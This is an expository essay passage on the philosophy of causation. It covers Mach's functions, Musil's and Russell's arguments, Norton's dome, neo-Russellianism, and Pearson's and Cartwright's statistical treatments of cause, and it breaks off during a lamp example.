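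### Are all dependences mutual and simultaneous?

Mach generalised from such cases in *Knowledge and Error*. He wrote that when we examine physical processes closely, it seems we can regard all immediate dependences as mutual and simultaneous. People talk of cause and effect when a dependence runs through many links they have not analysed.

Sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach the earth, so the warming of K now depends on what the sun was doing eight minutes ago. This is consistent with Mach's view, because he was talking only about immediate dependences. In *The Analysis of Sensations* he wrote that physicists now took account of continuity in space and time wherever they could, and he considered this an important advance on Newton's action at a distance.

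But the advance undermines his example of the masses, which involves action at a distance because distant masses fix one another's accelerations instantly. In Einstein's general theory of relativity, changes in gravitation travel at the speed of light. Einstein had already shown in 1905 that observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. Simultaneous dependence can therefore hold only between quantities at the same place. Physics has equations of this kind, such as the one that relates how fast the electric field is changing at a point to how the magnetic field varies around it. These equations differ greatly from the dependence between separate bodies with which Mach introduced the idea.

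Heat conduction raises a different problem because the exchange between S and K, though mutual, has a direction in time. The difference between their temperatures halves about every 21 seconds, whichever body is hotter. If the process ran backwards, the difference would grow, which the conduction equations do not allow. Newton's equations, by contrast, do allow the planets' motions to run backwards.

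Mach said that anyone who knows the positions and velocities in a well-defined mechanical system can "prophesy both backwards and forwards", as long as nothing outside disturbs it, and that similar considerations hold for any physical system. In practice, this is hardly true for heat. Two bodies that started at 100 and 0 degrees differ after ten minutes by about two ten-millionths of a degree, and two that started at 60 and 40 degrees differ by about four hundred-millionths. An ordinary thermometer would show 50 degrees for all four bodies, and nobody could tell the pairs apart from the readings. But this direction in time does not make S the cause and K the effect. An eliminativist can state it as one more regularity, that temperature differences shrink when nobody maintains them.

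Mach himself made a more damaging concession. He wrote that when elements depend on one another, change is possible only if some group of them "can be regarded as an independent variable". For example, if x + y = 10, x and y can change together, but if x − y = 4 as well, they must be 7 and 3. Mach inferred that scientists may be able to fill in the picture of the world when they have a large enough part of it, but cannot say what the world process as a whole will lead to.

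The phrase "can be regarded as" suggests that the investigator chooses the independent variable, which is true in a calculation. Once the four temperatures have settled, h = 21T_K, so we can calculate the heater's output from K's temperature as easily as the reverse. If somebody turns the heater down, K cools as the equation predicts. But if somebody packs ice around K and brings it down to 0 degrees, the equation gives a heater output of zero, although the heater is still running. As with the gas, only one choice of independent variable gives the right result when somebody interferes, and Mach's functions do not show which one.

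### Külpe, Cossmann and Lenin

Mach answered two critics of his proposal in a footnote to chapter V. The psychologist Oswald Külpe had objected to it in an article on how bodily and mental processes are related, and Cossmann in *Empirische Teleologie*, an 1899 book about purposes in nature. Mach said that their objections perhaps did not matter much, because investigators can extend or restrict the concept of function as the facts require. He added that functions were sufficient for the cases Cossmann had in mind, and that he had no other objection to empirical teleology.

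Mach tolerated questions about purposes because he thought investigators could reword any of them to leave purpose out. Kepler reasoned that the eye must be able to adjust its focus, since its purpose is to see clearly at different distances, and 150 years passed before anyone discovered how it does so. An investigator could instead start from the fact that the eye sees clearly at different distances, infer that something in it must change, and ask what changes. Mach regarded the search for purposes as a provisional method, useful while the connections are too complicated to follow.

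Yet in the same chapter Mach denied that an animal's future could determine how it prepares for later life, and said that the past of earlier generations does. If all dependence were mutual, the later stage would determine the earlier one as much as the reverse. He did have a reason that doesn't involve causes, which is that many animals prepare for a stage they do not live to reach. But he also wrote that the past "certainly has produced an effect", which is the kind of language he wanted to replace.

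Mach's answer to Külpe and Cossmann makes his proposal almost impossible to refute, but it also makes the proposal less of a change. If a function may include delays, one-way relations and independent variables, then a directed equation is a function too. Mach can then describe the heater and the ice correctly, but he has dropped only the word "cause". Karl Pearson, an English statistician who shared many of Mach's views, later extended the proposal to looser associations.

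Lenin attacked Mach in 1908 for a different reason, in a book against the Russian Marxists who had taken up Mach's philosophy. He held that laws, causes and necessity exist in nature whether or not anybody thinks about them, and that the human mind reflects them approximately. Mach's remark that mutual dependence exists only in the mind was open to this objection, although Mach always rejected the label of idealist. But someone could replace causes with functions and still hold that the planets obey equations that are independent of every mind. Lenin's argument doesn't address that position, because he treated objective law and causation as belonging together.

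### Musil's objection

Musil set out to test whether Mach's conclusions followed from a correct, or at least consistent, view of science. He agreed with Mach that physics works with functions, and that the concepts of force, thing and cause had moved into the background of scientific writing or had disappeared from it in their original form. He thought one could read even Newton's law of gravitation as a rule for calculating some values from others.

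A physicist may set aside what force ultimately is and treat it only as what it does in the equations. Musil considered this a sensible way of protecting results from philosophical surprises, and found it in Newton, Fechner and Kirchhoff. But it only limits what the physicist tries to describe, and doesn't show that there is nothing more to force than its role in the equations.

Mach went further and held that we should discard the idea of cause altogether, because the scientific picture of the world is complete without it. He treated the dependence in an equation as purely logical, the inference of one value from another, and recognised no other kind of necessity. Given the laws of motion, the path of a cannonball follows from its initial speed and direction, but it is simply a fact of experience that cannonballs obey those laws. Musil answered that such inferences need a basis in the things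 themselves, so some real dependence in nature must correspond to the equation. Mach could agree but add that this dependence is nothing more than the equation being true, so neither has so far shown that the other is wrong.

Musil's example of friction is more difficult for Mach. The equation relating work to heat is symmetric, but friction produces heat, and heat produces friction only by some quite different and indirect route. Stirring a gram of water with 4.2 joules of work warms it by about one degree. If a flame warms the water by the same amount, the equation still gives 4.2 joules of stirring, although nobody stirred it. Mach could add the heat from the flame to the equation, but it still wouldn't identify stirring and heating as things people do to the water and the rise in temperature as the result.

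Mach knew that some changes go only one way. He wrote that in these cases the mathematics allows two possibilities but only one is real, and that people need not see a metaphysical problem in this. Musil replied that in other cases both possibilities have a physical meaning, so this difference is a fact about nature that the functions leave out. This is Musil's best argument, because it uses Mach's own standard of complete description. It shows that something is missing, but not that it has to be causation. Part of what is missing is the direction of time, which physicists can state without mentioning causes.

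Musil also doubted that physicists would ever break every one-way connection down into mutual and simultaneous ones. Even if they did, he said, members of a chain that are not next to each other could still be causally related. In the row of four bodies, for example, every exchange between neighbours is mutual, yet the heater in S still warms K.

He did not claim to have refuted Mach. He thought experience could point towards either view, and that Mach had offered objections and useful guidance but no strict proof. Mach needed such a proof because he claimed that science had shown causes to be superfluous, so his claim remains unproved.

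### How recent scholars read Mach

Mach's writings on cause support several readings. In 1872 he redefined the cause as the totality of conditions, in 1883 he denied that there are causes in nature, and in *The Analysis of Sensations* he recommended a better concept. He also continued to apply the word "causal" to himself. According to the notes to *Three autobiographical manuscripts by Ernst Mach*, by "causal thinking" he meant constant conjunctions, or what he later called functional explanation in English, rather than forces or agents.

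In *Empiricism or Pragmatism?*, Erik Banks reads Mach as a realist about functions. On this reading, ordinary objects are rough collections of changing elements, and the functions that connect the elements take over the role of real objects. Dependences would then exist in the world, and Lenin's charge would fail. Gori and Guzzardi report that other scholars, such as Thomas Uebel, put more weight on Mach's view that scientists construct their concepts. They suggest that Mach wanted an inexact but workable reconstruction of the facts, and deliberately took no final position on what lies behind it. This fits most of his work better than it fits his 1883 sentence, which very much seems to take a final position.

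The disagreement is sharpest over inertia, the tendency of a body to keep moving in a straight line at a constant speed. Newton defined this motion relative to absolute space, which nobody can observe. Mach wanted to define it relative to other masses, such as the distant stars. John Norton (1995) thinks Mach was redescribing Newton's law in observable terms. Fay argues that Mach was proposing a hypothesis about what produces inertia, and points out that Mach also considered an unobserved medium that might determine how bodies move. Someone who only wanted to redescribe observations would have no use for such a medium.

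The two readings differ about what would happen if the stars began to move rapidly among one another. If the stars produce inertia, bodies on earth might behave differently, but if Mach was only redescribing Newton's law, there is no reason to expect this. Mach said that physicists would have to wait for such an experience to know whether his formula still held. Fay blames the long dispute on Mach's reluctance to use causal language. Mach wrote that the stars or the medium might "determine" inertial motion and avoided saying that they might cause it, so readers since his own lifetime have been able to read him either way.

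## Russell's argument from the equations of physics

Mach wanted to replace causes with functions because of how he thought people come to know nature. Bertrand Russell reached a similar conclusion from the equations of gravitational astronomy. In *On the Notion of Cause*, Russell (1913) argued that physics has stopped looking for causes because there are none. His main target was the "law of causality", the principle that every event has a cause and that the same cause always has the same effect. Philosophers took this principle to be an assumption of all science, but Russell thought it survived, like the monarchy, only because people wrongly supposed it did no harm.

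The paper contains several arguments, and a reader can accept some without the others. Its arguments against the law of causality are stronger than its arguments against causes in general.

### An earthquake before the ticket

Russell began by asking what the law of causality meant. He found three incompatible definitions in a dictionary of philosophy, so he worked out his own version: for every event e₁, there is an event e₂ and a length of time τ such that, whenever e₁ occurs, e₂ follows after τ.

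Russell included τ because he thought a cause could not come immediately before its effect. No two instants are next to each other, since there is always a third between them. A cause could still last for a while and end when the effect begins. But if it changes during that time, only its later half borders on the effect, then only the later half of that half, and so on without end. If it doesn't change, it is strange for it to do nothing for a while and then suddenly produce the effect. Russell concluded that there must be a gap between cause and effect.

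Something may interfere during any gap between cause and effect. For example, an earthquake may upset a ticket machine after someone puts in a penny but before the ticket comes out. To guarantee the ticket, we would have to include in the cause the absence of earthquakes and of everything else that might interfere. But once the cause includes the whole surroundings, it will almost certainly never happen again, so a law about what always follows it is useless. Mill's sum of all the conditions has the same problem, because he wanted causes both to be complete and to recur.

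Russell's argument for a gap in time between cause and effect is weak. He assumed, as one of the dictionary's definitions required, that an effect has a single cause with nothing superfluous in it. But a falling stone's speed at noon depends on its speed one second earlier, half a second earlier, a quarter of a second earlier and so on. This list has no last member, but that doesn't prevent any of the earlier states from being a cause.

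The earthquake is a better argument, but it shows only that pennies don't always produce tickets. When there is no earthquake, this penny may still have produced this ticket. Russell himself allowed people to call one event the cause of another if the second usually follows the first, so that striking a match causes it to light even though damp matches fail. He was also willing to say that night causes day in this loose sense, which Mill had worked hard to avoid. De Angelis (2024), in *Causality in Physics*, gives the usual objection that night and day both result from the earth's rotation. Russell's loose sense of "cause" is only an association, so it can't distinguish one event causing another from both having a common cause.

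### What "determines" means

Russell concluded that the asymmetry people see between cause and effect is an illusion. Many people who doubt that causes compel their effects still think that a cause determines its effect in a way that the effect does not determine the cause. Russell argued that "determine" has only one precise meaning, that one thing is a function of another. Poison, drowning and old age all lead to death, so the cause seems to fix the effect but not the reverse. He thought this was only because people describe the death vaguely and its causes precisely. If the cause is instead drinking a dose of arsenic and the effect is the whole state of the world five minutes later, one cause can have many different effects.

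The example shows that unequal descriptions can create an asymmetry, but not that equal descriptions always remove it. Suppose we describe the contents of a sealed, insulated flask only by the temperature of the water and the amount of ice. Hot water with a little ice in it will be warm water an hour later. But warm water may have contained ice an hour ago or been warm all along. The two descriptions are equally vague, yet the earlier state fixes the later one and not the reverse. To restore the symmetry, we would have to describe every molecule.

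Russell also noticed that his definition of determination was too broad. However a particle moves, its position is some function of time, even if nobody could ever write the function down, so the universe would count as determined whatever happened in it. He suggested that time must not appear explicitly in a law, so that acceleration may depend on where bodies are but not on the date. He thought this reduced the difficulty but did not know whether it removed it.

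### Two masses computed forwards and backwards

Russell's main argument is that advanced sciences have replaced statements about causes with equations between the states of whole systems. Mach's two gravitating masses illustrate this. A again has a mass of 1 and B a mass of 3, and they move along the same line. At time 0, A is at position 0 and B at 10. At time 1, A is at 0.1 and B at 10.1. At both times they are 10 units apart, so A accelerates towards B at 3/10² = 0.03 and B towards A at 1/10² = 0.01.

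Without gravity, each body would cover the same distance in every unit of time. Gravity adds the acceleration, so approximately

next position = 2 × present position − last position + acceleration.

This puts A at 2 × 0.1 − 0 + 0.03 = 0.23 at time 2, and B at 2 × 10.1 − 10 − 0.01 = 10.19. The same steps give 0.39 and 10.27 at time 3. (Shorter steps would make the calculation more accurate.) We can also rearrange the rule:

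last position = 2 × present position − next position + acceleration.

This is the same rule with "last" and "next" exchanged. Someone who knows only the positions at times 2 and 3 can use it to find that A was at 2 × 0.23 − 0.39 + 0.03 = 0.1 at time 1. They can then continue back through time 0 to time −1, when A was at −0.07 and B at 9.89.

In such a system, Russell wrote, nothing is a cause and nothing an effect, and "there is merely a formula". The positions at any two times fix the positions at all others, and the future determines the past in exactly the same sense as the past determines the future. Russell also answered the problem of repetition: the two masses may never be in the same positions again, but the same equation will still hold. An equation requires only that the same kinds of quantity recur, such as mass and distance, even if their values are new every time. This improves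 on Mach, whose remark that nature exists only once counted against functions as much as against causes.

Gravity is not a special case. If we run a film of the planets backwards, every velocity is reversed, but the accelerations and the distances between the planets are the same as before, so the reversed motion also obeys Newton's law. De Angelis notes that the basic equations of electromagnetism and quantum mechanics are also symmetric in time to a very good approximation. (There are small exceptions among elementary particles.)

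In *Causation in Physics*, Weaver (2025) defends the opposing view that causes belong to fundamental physics. In the first section, *An Introduction to a Debate*, Weaver replies to the argument from the reversed film. A motion that is an effect in the original film may be a cause in the reversed one, but these are two different processes. Causation is asymmetric only in the sense that, if one event causes another, the second does not also cause the first. Neither film contains two events that cause each other. This reply is correct, and it shows that symmetric laws are compatible with causes. But it doesn't explain what makes one direction the causal one in the process that actually occurs, since both films obey the same equations.

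Weaver also argues that forces cause accelerations at the same instant, so we shouldn't expect the laws to express a one-way dependence of later states on earlier ones. This avoids Russell's gap, but we still need a reason to call the force, rather than the acceleration, the cause. We can calculate the force from the acceleration as easily as the acceleration from the force, and De Angelis points out that physicists working in a rotating frame of reference introduce centrifugal forces to account for the accelerations they observe.

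The symmetry matters most when someone asks what would have happened otherwise. Suppose A had been at 0.33 at time 2 instead of 0.23. We could keep its positions at times 0 and 1 and imagine that somebody pushed it before time 2. Or we could assume nobody pushed it, so it must have been somewhere else at time 0 or time 1. Most people choose the push because they treat the past as fixed, but the equation gives no reason to prefer either answer. Russell accepted the second answer even for human wishes, and wrote that if our present wishes were different, the past would have been different too.

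### Physicists' words and physicists' experiments

Physicists today use the word "cause", contrary to Russell's claim that it never occurs in advanced sciences. A 2006 paper in *Physical Review Letters*, a leading physics journal, is titled "Softening Caused by Profuse Shear Banding in a Bulk Metallic Glass". Physicists also call many phenomena "effects", such as the photoelectric effect, in which light shining on a metal releases electrons.

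Whether physicists use the word "cause" settles little about whether physics involves the notion. Norton (2003) observes in *Causation as Folk Science* that someone could describe a bank robbery in minute detail without using the word "robbery". He thinks the notion of cause is not present in physics in this way, and he contrasts it with energy. Physicists and chemists measure energy in joules wherever they find it and can follow it from one form to another, but they have nothing comparable for causes.

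Weaver argues that physicists rely on causal knowledge that the equations do not contain, because experimenters succeed by mastering causes. For example, an experimenter who wants to free electrons from a metal knows to shine light on it. Russell could reply that the equations for the light, the metal and the experimenter already cover this. However, nobody has those equations with the numbers filled in, and in practice physicists apply their laws to small parts of the world that other things can disturb.

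A whole-state equation requires an enormous amount of information. Since no influence travels faster than light, what happens here in ten seconds may depend on anything now within 3 million kilometres, nearly eight times the distance to the moon. *On Causality and Predictivity* (Anselmi, 2026) uses this to argue that nobody can strictly predict anything. A body that has never sent us a signal, which Anselmi calls a "disruptor", could always arrive in the meantime and make the prediction false. We can only make a forecast, hope that nothing interferes, and check afterwards. Russell's earthquake is therefore a problem for his equations too, unless they include the whole region from which an influence could arrive.

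Russell dealt with this by defining a relatively isolated system as one that behaves in the same way, within some margin of error, however the rest of the universe is arranged. He thought isolated systems were important for discovering laws but had no theoretical importance once a science was finished. He also regarded "A causes B" as the simplest case of isolation. This explains well why the penny usually produces a ticket, since what happens on the moon, for example, makes no difference to the machine.

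But isolation can depend on the direction of time in a way that Russell did not discuss. Suppose a ball rolls across a carpet and stops. We can work out whether it will still be there in a minute without knowing the exact motions of the carpet's molecules, but we need those motions to work out whether it was rolling a minute ago, because friction has turned the ball's motion into heat. If we keep the ball where it is, change those motions at random and calculate backwards, we will almost certainly find that it never rolled. The ball is therefore isolated when we calculate forwards but not when we calculate backwards, although the laws for its molecules are the same in both directions.

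### Where a direction could come from

The ball example shows that symmetric laws alone do not account for the world we see. Nearly every arrangement of molecules that looks like a ball at rest has a past in which the ball was already at rest, yet balls at rest have often been rolling. Physicists and philosophers usually trace this to the early universe. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements would look the same from the outside, so few arrangements would produce a low-entropy state. According to *Taming Entanglement* (2025), the philosopher David Albert gave the name "past hypothesis" to the assumption that the universe had extremely low entropy at or near its beginning. On this common view, the direction of everyday processes comes from that assumption together with a probability distribution that treats both directions of time alike.

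Albert and Barry Loewer also use the past hypothesis to explain the direction of causation. Suppose someone throws a stone into a pond at noon. If she had decided not to, there would have been no ripples at one minute past, but her breakfast would have been the same. On their account, the past has to fit both the present surroundings and the low-entropy beginning, so a small change in her brain at noon makes hardly any visible difference to it. No low-entropy condition constrains the future, so the same change can make a large difference to it.

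As Weaver reports, Loewer admits that if determinism is true, people's decisions also have some influence on the past. This is close to what Russell said about wishes. But Loewer's account explains why nobody could use that influence, if it is limited to microscopic details that nobody can observe or control.

Weaver's own objection concerns much smaller events, such as the collision of two gas molecules. Each molecule changes the other's velocity, which Weaver regards as causation. But two molecules are too few to have an entropy that rises, and in a gas at equilibrium, collisions continue without any increase in entropy. Weaver adds that collisions make entropy increase, so the increase can't explain their direction. This last point is unconvincing. If somebody reversed the velocity of every molecule in a gas whose entropy had been rising, the same kind of collisions would make it fall,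 so something besides the collisions must account for the increase. But Albert and Loewer would probably have to accept that a single collision has no causal direction of its own, and people who find it obvious that it does will regard this as a serious problem for their account.

In Huw Price's account, which Weaver also describes, people who call A a cause of B regard A as something they could use to bring about B. Price traces the difference between cause and effect to the standpoint of people deciding what to do, who treat their own choice as open and much of the past as known. Russell had suggested something similar when he wrote that people have wishes about the future more than about the past because they remember only the past.

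Weaver objects that lightning caused thunder long before there were people. Price could answer that we can apply a concept to times when nobody had it, just as we can call a prehistoric mushroom poisonous to humans. A harder question is why all agents are oriented in the same direction in time. The best answer is probably that agents depend on memory, food and other things that exist only because entropy is rising, in which case Price's account also needs the low-entropy past.

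Waves are another possible source of direction. If a radio transmitter starts up at noon, its wave reaches a town 300 kilometres away a thousandth of a second later. The equations of electromagnetism have another solution with the same current in the transmitter. In that solution, a wave passes the town a thousandth of a second before noon, closes in on the transmitter from all sides and reaches it just as the current starts. People observe the first kind of process all the time and the second hardly ever.

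Anselmi concludes that the current is not the cause of the wave, because the current fits both solutions and only conditions far away decide between them. The incoming wave is merely very improbable, since waves from every direction would have to be coordinated in advance. In *No Place for Causes?*, Frisch rejects the arguments that physics has no room for an asymmetric relation like causation, and defends using causal models alongside a theory's equations. Astronomy shows why such models are attractive. If two telescopes record the same point of light, astronomers infer a star. The equations also allow two unrelated waves that happen to match, but astronomers ignore this possibility because nothing would have coordinated the waves.

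Both sides therefore assume that waves arriving from different places are independent unless they have a common source. Nobody assumes the same about departing waves, because two parts of the light from a star remain correlated long after they have separated. Frisch can call the assumption about arriving waves causal, and his opponents can call it a consequence of the special early universe. But the equations of electromagnetism don't contain it, so a physicist using only those equations could not infer that the star exists. According to Frisch (2020), in *Notes to Causation in Physics*, physicists were already debating this in 1909, and Einstein appeared on both sides.

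### Norton's dome and causation as folk science

Norton agrees with Russell that causes are not part of fundamental physics, but his best-known example is a problem for Russell too. Norton imagines a mass that slides without friction on a dome. Let r be the distance from the top, measured along the surface. The dome is shaped so that its surface lies 2r^(3/2)/(3g) below the top, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The outward pull along the surface then gives the mass an acceleration equal to the square root of r:

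r″ = √r.

If the mass starts at rest at the top, it can stay there forever, because r = 0 solves the equation. But for any time T there is another solution, in which the mass stays at the top until T and then moves in some direction according to

r = (t − T)⁴/144.

Its acceleration is then (t − T)²/12, which equals the square root of r. With distances in metres and times in seconds, it has moved about 7 millimetres one second after T and 56 centimetres after three seconds. Nothing pushes it, and the dome does not change at T.

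This is consistent with Newton's first law, that a body with no net force on it does not accelerate. At T the mass is still at the top, where the net force is zero, and so is its acceleration. At every later moment it is away from the top, where a net force acts on it. T is the last moment of rest, so there is no first moment of motion at which to look for a cause.

Norton also explains the motion by running it backwards. Someone at the rim slides the mass towards the top. If they push too gently, it turns back, and if they push too hard, it goes over. With exactly the right push, it stops at the top and can stay there for any length of time. In reverse, the mass rests at the top and then slides off. The argument fails for a hemisphere, because the mass would take infinitely long to reach the top.

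The theory doesn't even supply probabilities for when the mass will move. If every future second were equally likely, each would have a probability of zero, and the probability that the mass ever moves would also be zero. A rule like the one for radioactive decay would work, but it requires an average waiting time, and nothing in the set-up fixes one.

Norton (2006), in *The Dome*, rejects the complaints that the dome is unphysical, that it rests on an incomplete version of Newton's theory, and that it relies on illegitimate idealisations. No real dome could have this shape, since its curvature is infinite at the top and real surfaces consist of atoms. Clifford's hypothesis of continuity would also exclude the motion, because the fourth rate of change of the mass's position jumps from 0 to 1/6 at T. We can therefore learn little about actual masses from the example. But it does show that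 Newton's laws of motion don't by themselves guarantee that every change has a cause, or guarantee what Russell offered in place of causes. He held that throughout physics the positions at two times fix the positions at all others, but a mass that was at the top at both times may be anywhere on the dome later.

The dome is part of a larger argument that Norton states as a dilemma. If the claim that nature obeys cause and effect excludes anything, scientists have found or may find exceptions to it. Seventeenth-century philosophers demoted purposes as causes. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act directly on another across empty space, but by the nineteenth century physicists had reluctantly accepted that gravity did so. Determinism seemed safe until quantum theory, which predicts only that a radium-221 atom has an even chance of decaying in the next 30 seconds. Philosophers responded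 by allowing causes that only raise probabilities. But if people can keep adjusting the notion of cause to fit any theory, the claim excludes nothing and is an empty compliment.

This argument works well against a universal law of causality. It is less effective against particular causal claims, which do rule out some possibilities. Someone who says that the acid made the holes in a piece of foil can be wrong, whether or not everything has a cause.

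Norton accepts such claims as "folk science". He compares causes with caloric, the fluid that scientists once identified with heat. There is no such fluid, but heat behaves just as a conserved fluid would when it flows along a metal bar and none of it turns into work. Similarly, modern physics implies that in suitable conditions things behave as if there were causes. He says causes have a "derivative reality" because people don't freely invent them, even though they are not among the basic things that physics describes. In later work, Norton stresses that science has discovered many ways in which things are connected, and that he is not repeating Hume's doubts.

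Temperature is a better comparison than caloric, since most people would say that caloric does not exist. A single molecule has no temperature, and temperature does not appear in the equations for its motion, but nobody concludes from this that the sun isn't hot. If causes resemble temperature, their absence from the basic equations is no reason to deny that they are real.

### Real but not fundamental

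Few philosophers now accept Russell's original conclusion. Jovanović and Lazarević (2025), in *How Causal Realism Survived Russell's Attack*, report that most philosophers who work on causation still believe it is a real feature of the world, independent of minds. Russell himself changed his mind, writing in 1927 that "all science rests upon induction and causality" (quoted in Frisch).

Many philosophers of physics accept a compromise called neo-Russellianism. Linford (2025), in *Without microphysical causation, just anything cannot begin to exist just anywhere*, defines it as the view that causation is not physically fundamental, but that causal relations are real and help people choose effective strategies. It keeps Russell's view of the basic equations but rejects causal eliminativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics* explains that these claims are compatible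 because what makes a causal statement true may depend entirely on physical features of the world without itself being part of basic physics. Eliminativists have to show that this is impossible, and Russell's paper does not show it.

Linford lists several arguments for neo-Russellianism. Some appeal to two-way determination or to failures of determinism like the dome. Another is that, in general relativity, the planets need no cause to keep them in orbit because they are following their natural motion in curved spacetime. A further argument is that every event depends on an enormous region, whereas causes are usually local events. A thrown rock is a local event, but the exact state of the window it breaks depends on everything in that region.

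Weaver answers that the full cause may be just as large, and that deciding which part of it matters for an explanation is a separate task. Linford doubts that this is enough. Suppose a person raises an arm, and only one of two circuits in the brain is connected to the muscles. The exact motion of every molecule in the arm depends on both circuits, since each slightly affects its surroundings. But whether the arm goes up depends only on the connected circuit. We can
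 say this only if we ignore microscopic differences, which is why neo-Russellians place causes at the larger scale. This also rebuts the eliminativist claim that Sam's prayer contributed as much to putting out the fire as Sara's hose did. The prayer affected where the molecules ended up, but not whether the fire went out.

Linford's paper mainly aims to answer an old objection from Thomas Hobbes, Jonathan Edwards and Arthur Prior, who thought that if things could begin without causes, nothing would explain why just any object doesn't appear at any time and place. Linford replies that neo-Russellians can explain this without appealing to causes. Conservation of electric charge, for example, prevents an electron from appearing on its own, whether or not anything causes electrons to appear. The dome supports this reply. The mass may start moving without a cause, but Newton's equation still requires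 it to start from the top and then follow a particular path.

Anselmi wants to go further and remove causality from fundamental physics, partly because some theories of quantum gravity violate it over extremely short times. The argument begins with an equation in which a particle's acceleration at a given moment depends on the force over the brief interval that follows. If somebody outside the system controls the force, the future seems to affect the present. But if the force comes from a spring attached to the particle, the particle's starting position and velocity determine its whole motion, and the future no longer seems to affect the present. Anselmi infers that only something outside a system can be a cause and that, since everything belongs to some larger system, a true cause would have to be outside nature.

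The first inference is reasonable, and it fits the gas in the cylinder, where the direction of dependence came from the person at the piston. The second goes too far. A causal claim about the gas requires only that the person be outside the cylinder, and they can be outside it while still being part of nature. If we enlarge the system to include the person, the original claim about the cylinder is still true, although we may then have to look outside the larger system for the causes of what the person does.

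Other recent papers keep causation but place it at the larger scale. Papineau (2025) asks what causation must be like if researchers can infer causes from probabilities, as they do in fields where they cannot experiment. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026) quotes Papineau's view that causation is "an essentially macroscopic phenomenon" and warns physicists not to rely on intuitions about the direction of time when interpreting quantum theory.

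Neo-Russellians reject Russell's view that people would lose nothing by dropping the notion of cause. They accept Nancy Cartwright's argument that people need it to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones.

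## Choosing actions when different causes fit the same dependences

Karl Pearson carried Mach's proposal into statistics, where exact functions are rare. In *The Grammar of Science* (1892), he used "cause" only for an earlier stage in a routine of perceptions, and he saw no necessity in the routine. The third edition (1911) went further, with a chapter on the insufficiency of causation. Like Mach, Pearson now stressed that nothing repeats exactly. He thought scientists find instead that roughly similar things follow roughly similar things, and that they can measure how closely the two go together.

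Pearson used the contingency table, which he had set out in *On the Theory of Contingency and Its Relation to Association* (1904). An investigator might sort pairs of fathers and sons into rows by the father's height and columns by the son's, then count the pairs in each cell. If the heights were unrelated, the pairs in every row would be spread over the columns in the same proportions. At the other extreme, each row would have only one occupied cell, however finely the investigator divided the heights. Pearson thought causation could be nothing more than this extreme case, in which the occupied cells would form a curve, and that this curve was one of Mach's functions. He regarded causation and Mach's functions as ideal limits that no actual table reaches.

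This approach suited Pearson's subject, heredity. A son's height depends on his parents, earlier ancestors and upbringing, and nobody could study these influences separately. But Pearson could measure the correlation between fathers' and sons' heights, which was about 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. That is enough for forecasting, since it implies that the sons of men 4 inches taller than average are about 2 inches taller than average.

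In 1899, Pearson and two colleagues discussed a collection of skulls from the Paris catacombs. Length and breadth were almost unrelated among the men's skulls and among the women's, but they were correlated in the whole collection because men's skulls tend to be both longer and broader. Pearson called such a correlation spurious, although the figures for the whole collection were as accurate as those for each sex. To call it spurious, he needed some idea of what a genuine correlation would show, and he could not get that from the figures.

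### Insurance that doesn't lengthen life

Cartwright's *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979) begins with a letter from TIAA-CREF, a company that insures American college teachers. The company wrote that its life insurance customers live longer on average than those of insurers that serve the general public, but that it would be untrue to tell her she would live longer if she bought a policy. The association is real, presumably because college teachers are healthier than most people to begin with, but buying a policy is useless as a way to live longer.

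Cartwright distinguished laws of association, which state how often things occur together, from causal laws, such as the law that smoking causes lung cancer. She counted the equations of physics as laws of association. She agreed with Russell that nobody can derive causal laws from them, but she argued that people need causal laws to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. She regarded this difference as a matter of fact that doesn't depend on what anyone believes or wants. For example, spraying oil on swamps stops malaria from spreading, but burying contaminated blankets doesn't.

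Decision theorists usually measured a strategy's effectiveness by the conditional probability of reaching the goal given that someone follows the strategy. By that measure, people who want to live longer should buy the policy. The obvious fix is to compare people who are alike in other respects, such as college teachers with and without a policy. Cartwright's main point was that nobody can tell which respects should match without already knowing some causes.

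One of her examples was a population in which smoking causes heart disease, exercise prevents it, and smokers exercise more than other people. With invented figures for 1,000 people, the cases of heart disease might be:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| People who exercise | 40 of 400 (10%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| People who don't | 40 of 100 (40%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Everyone | 80 of 500 (16%) | 125 of 500 (25%) |

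Suppose smokers have less heart disease than non-smokers overall, although smoking makes it more likely both for people who exercise and for people who don't. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Under Cartwright's rule, we compare smokers with non-smokers within groups that share the other causes of heart disease, then weight each group by its share of the population. If half the people exercise, the weighted risk is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25% for someone who smokes and 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5% for someone who doesn't. The rule therefore gives the correct result that smoking is a bad way to avoid heart disease.

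Now suppose that the numbers stay the same, but the people in the top row are thin instead of fond of exercise, many of them are thin because smoking has reduced their appetite, and being thin protects the heart. Someone deciding whether to smoke should now compare 16% with 25%, because smoking would probably make them thin. Cartwright's rule allows for this, since it doesn't hold fixed anything that the strategy brings about. In this imaginary population, smoking is good for the heart. Nobody could tell from the numbers which advice to give, because they don't show whether the top row represents a separate cause of good health or a result of smoking.

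Cartwright also used a real case, in which critics accused Berkeley's graduate school of discriminating against women, whom it rejected more often than men. Peter Bickel and two colleagues found that the difference disappeared within most departments. Women tended to apply to departments that rejected most of their applicants. Cartwright observed that nobody would accept this defence if the difference had disappeared only when investigators sorted applicants by how well they roller-skated. People accept it for departments because they know that applying to an overcrowded department causes rejection.

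The example is more complicated than she allowed, because being a woman may have influenced which department a person applied to. If it did, the department was a step between sex and rejection, and under her own rule investigators should not hold it fixed. Holding it fixed does make sense for finding out whether departments treated men and women alike, but not for finding out whether women had a worse chance overall. This strengthens her argument, though, because to choose the right comparison investigators again have to know how the factors are causally connected.

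Cartwright argued that misleading links, such as one with roller-skating, can pass any statistical test we like and persist from one sample to the next. They therefore need not be accidents of limited data that would vanish in the true probabilities. She concluded that two worlds could share all their laws of association and still have different causal laws.

### One table and three answers

An observer notes once a minute whether two lamps, X and Y, are on or off. Each lamp is on half the time, and the two are in the same state 80% of the time. The observer wants Y on and wonders whether switching X on by hand would help.

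Three different arrangements of lamps X and Y would produce the same table of readings. If Y has a light sensor that responds to X and is correct 80% of the time, switching X on gives Y = 1 with probability 0.8. If the sensor is on X and responds to Y, switching X on doesn't affect Y, so the probability stays at 0.5. It also stays at 0.5 if a hidden timer controls both lamps, with an occasional error.

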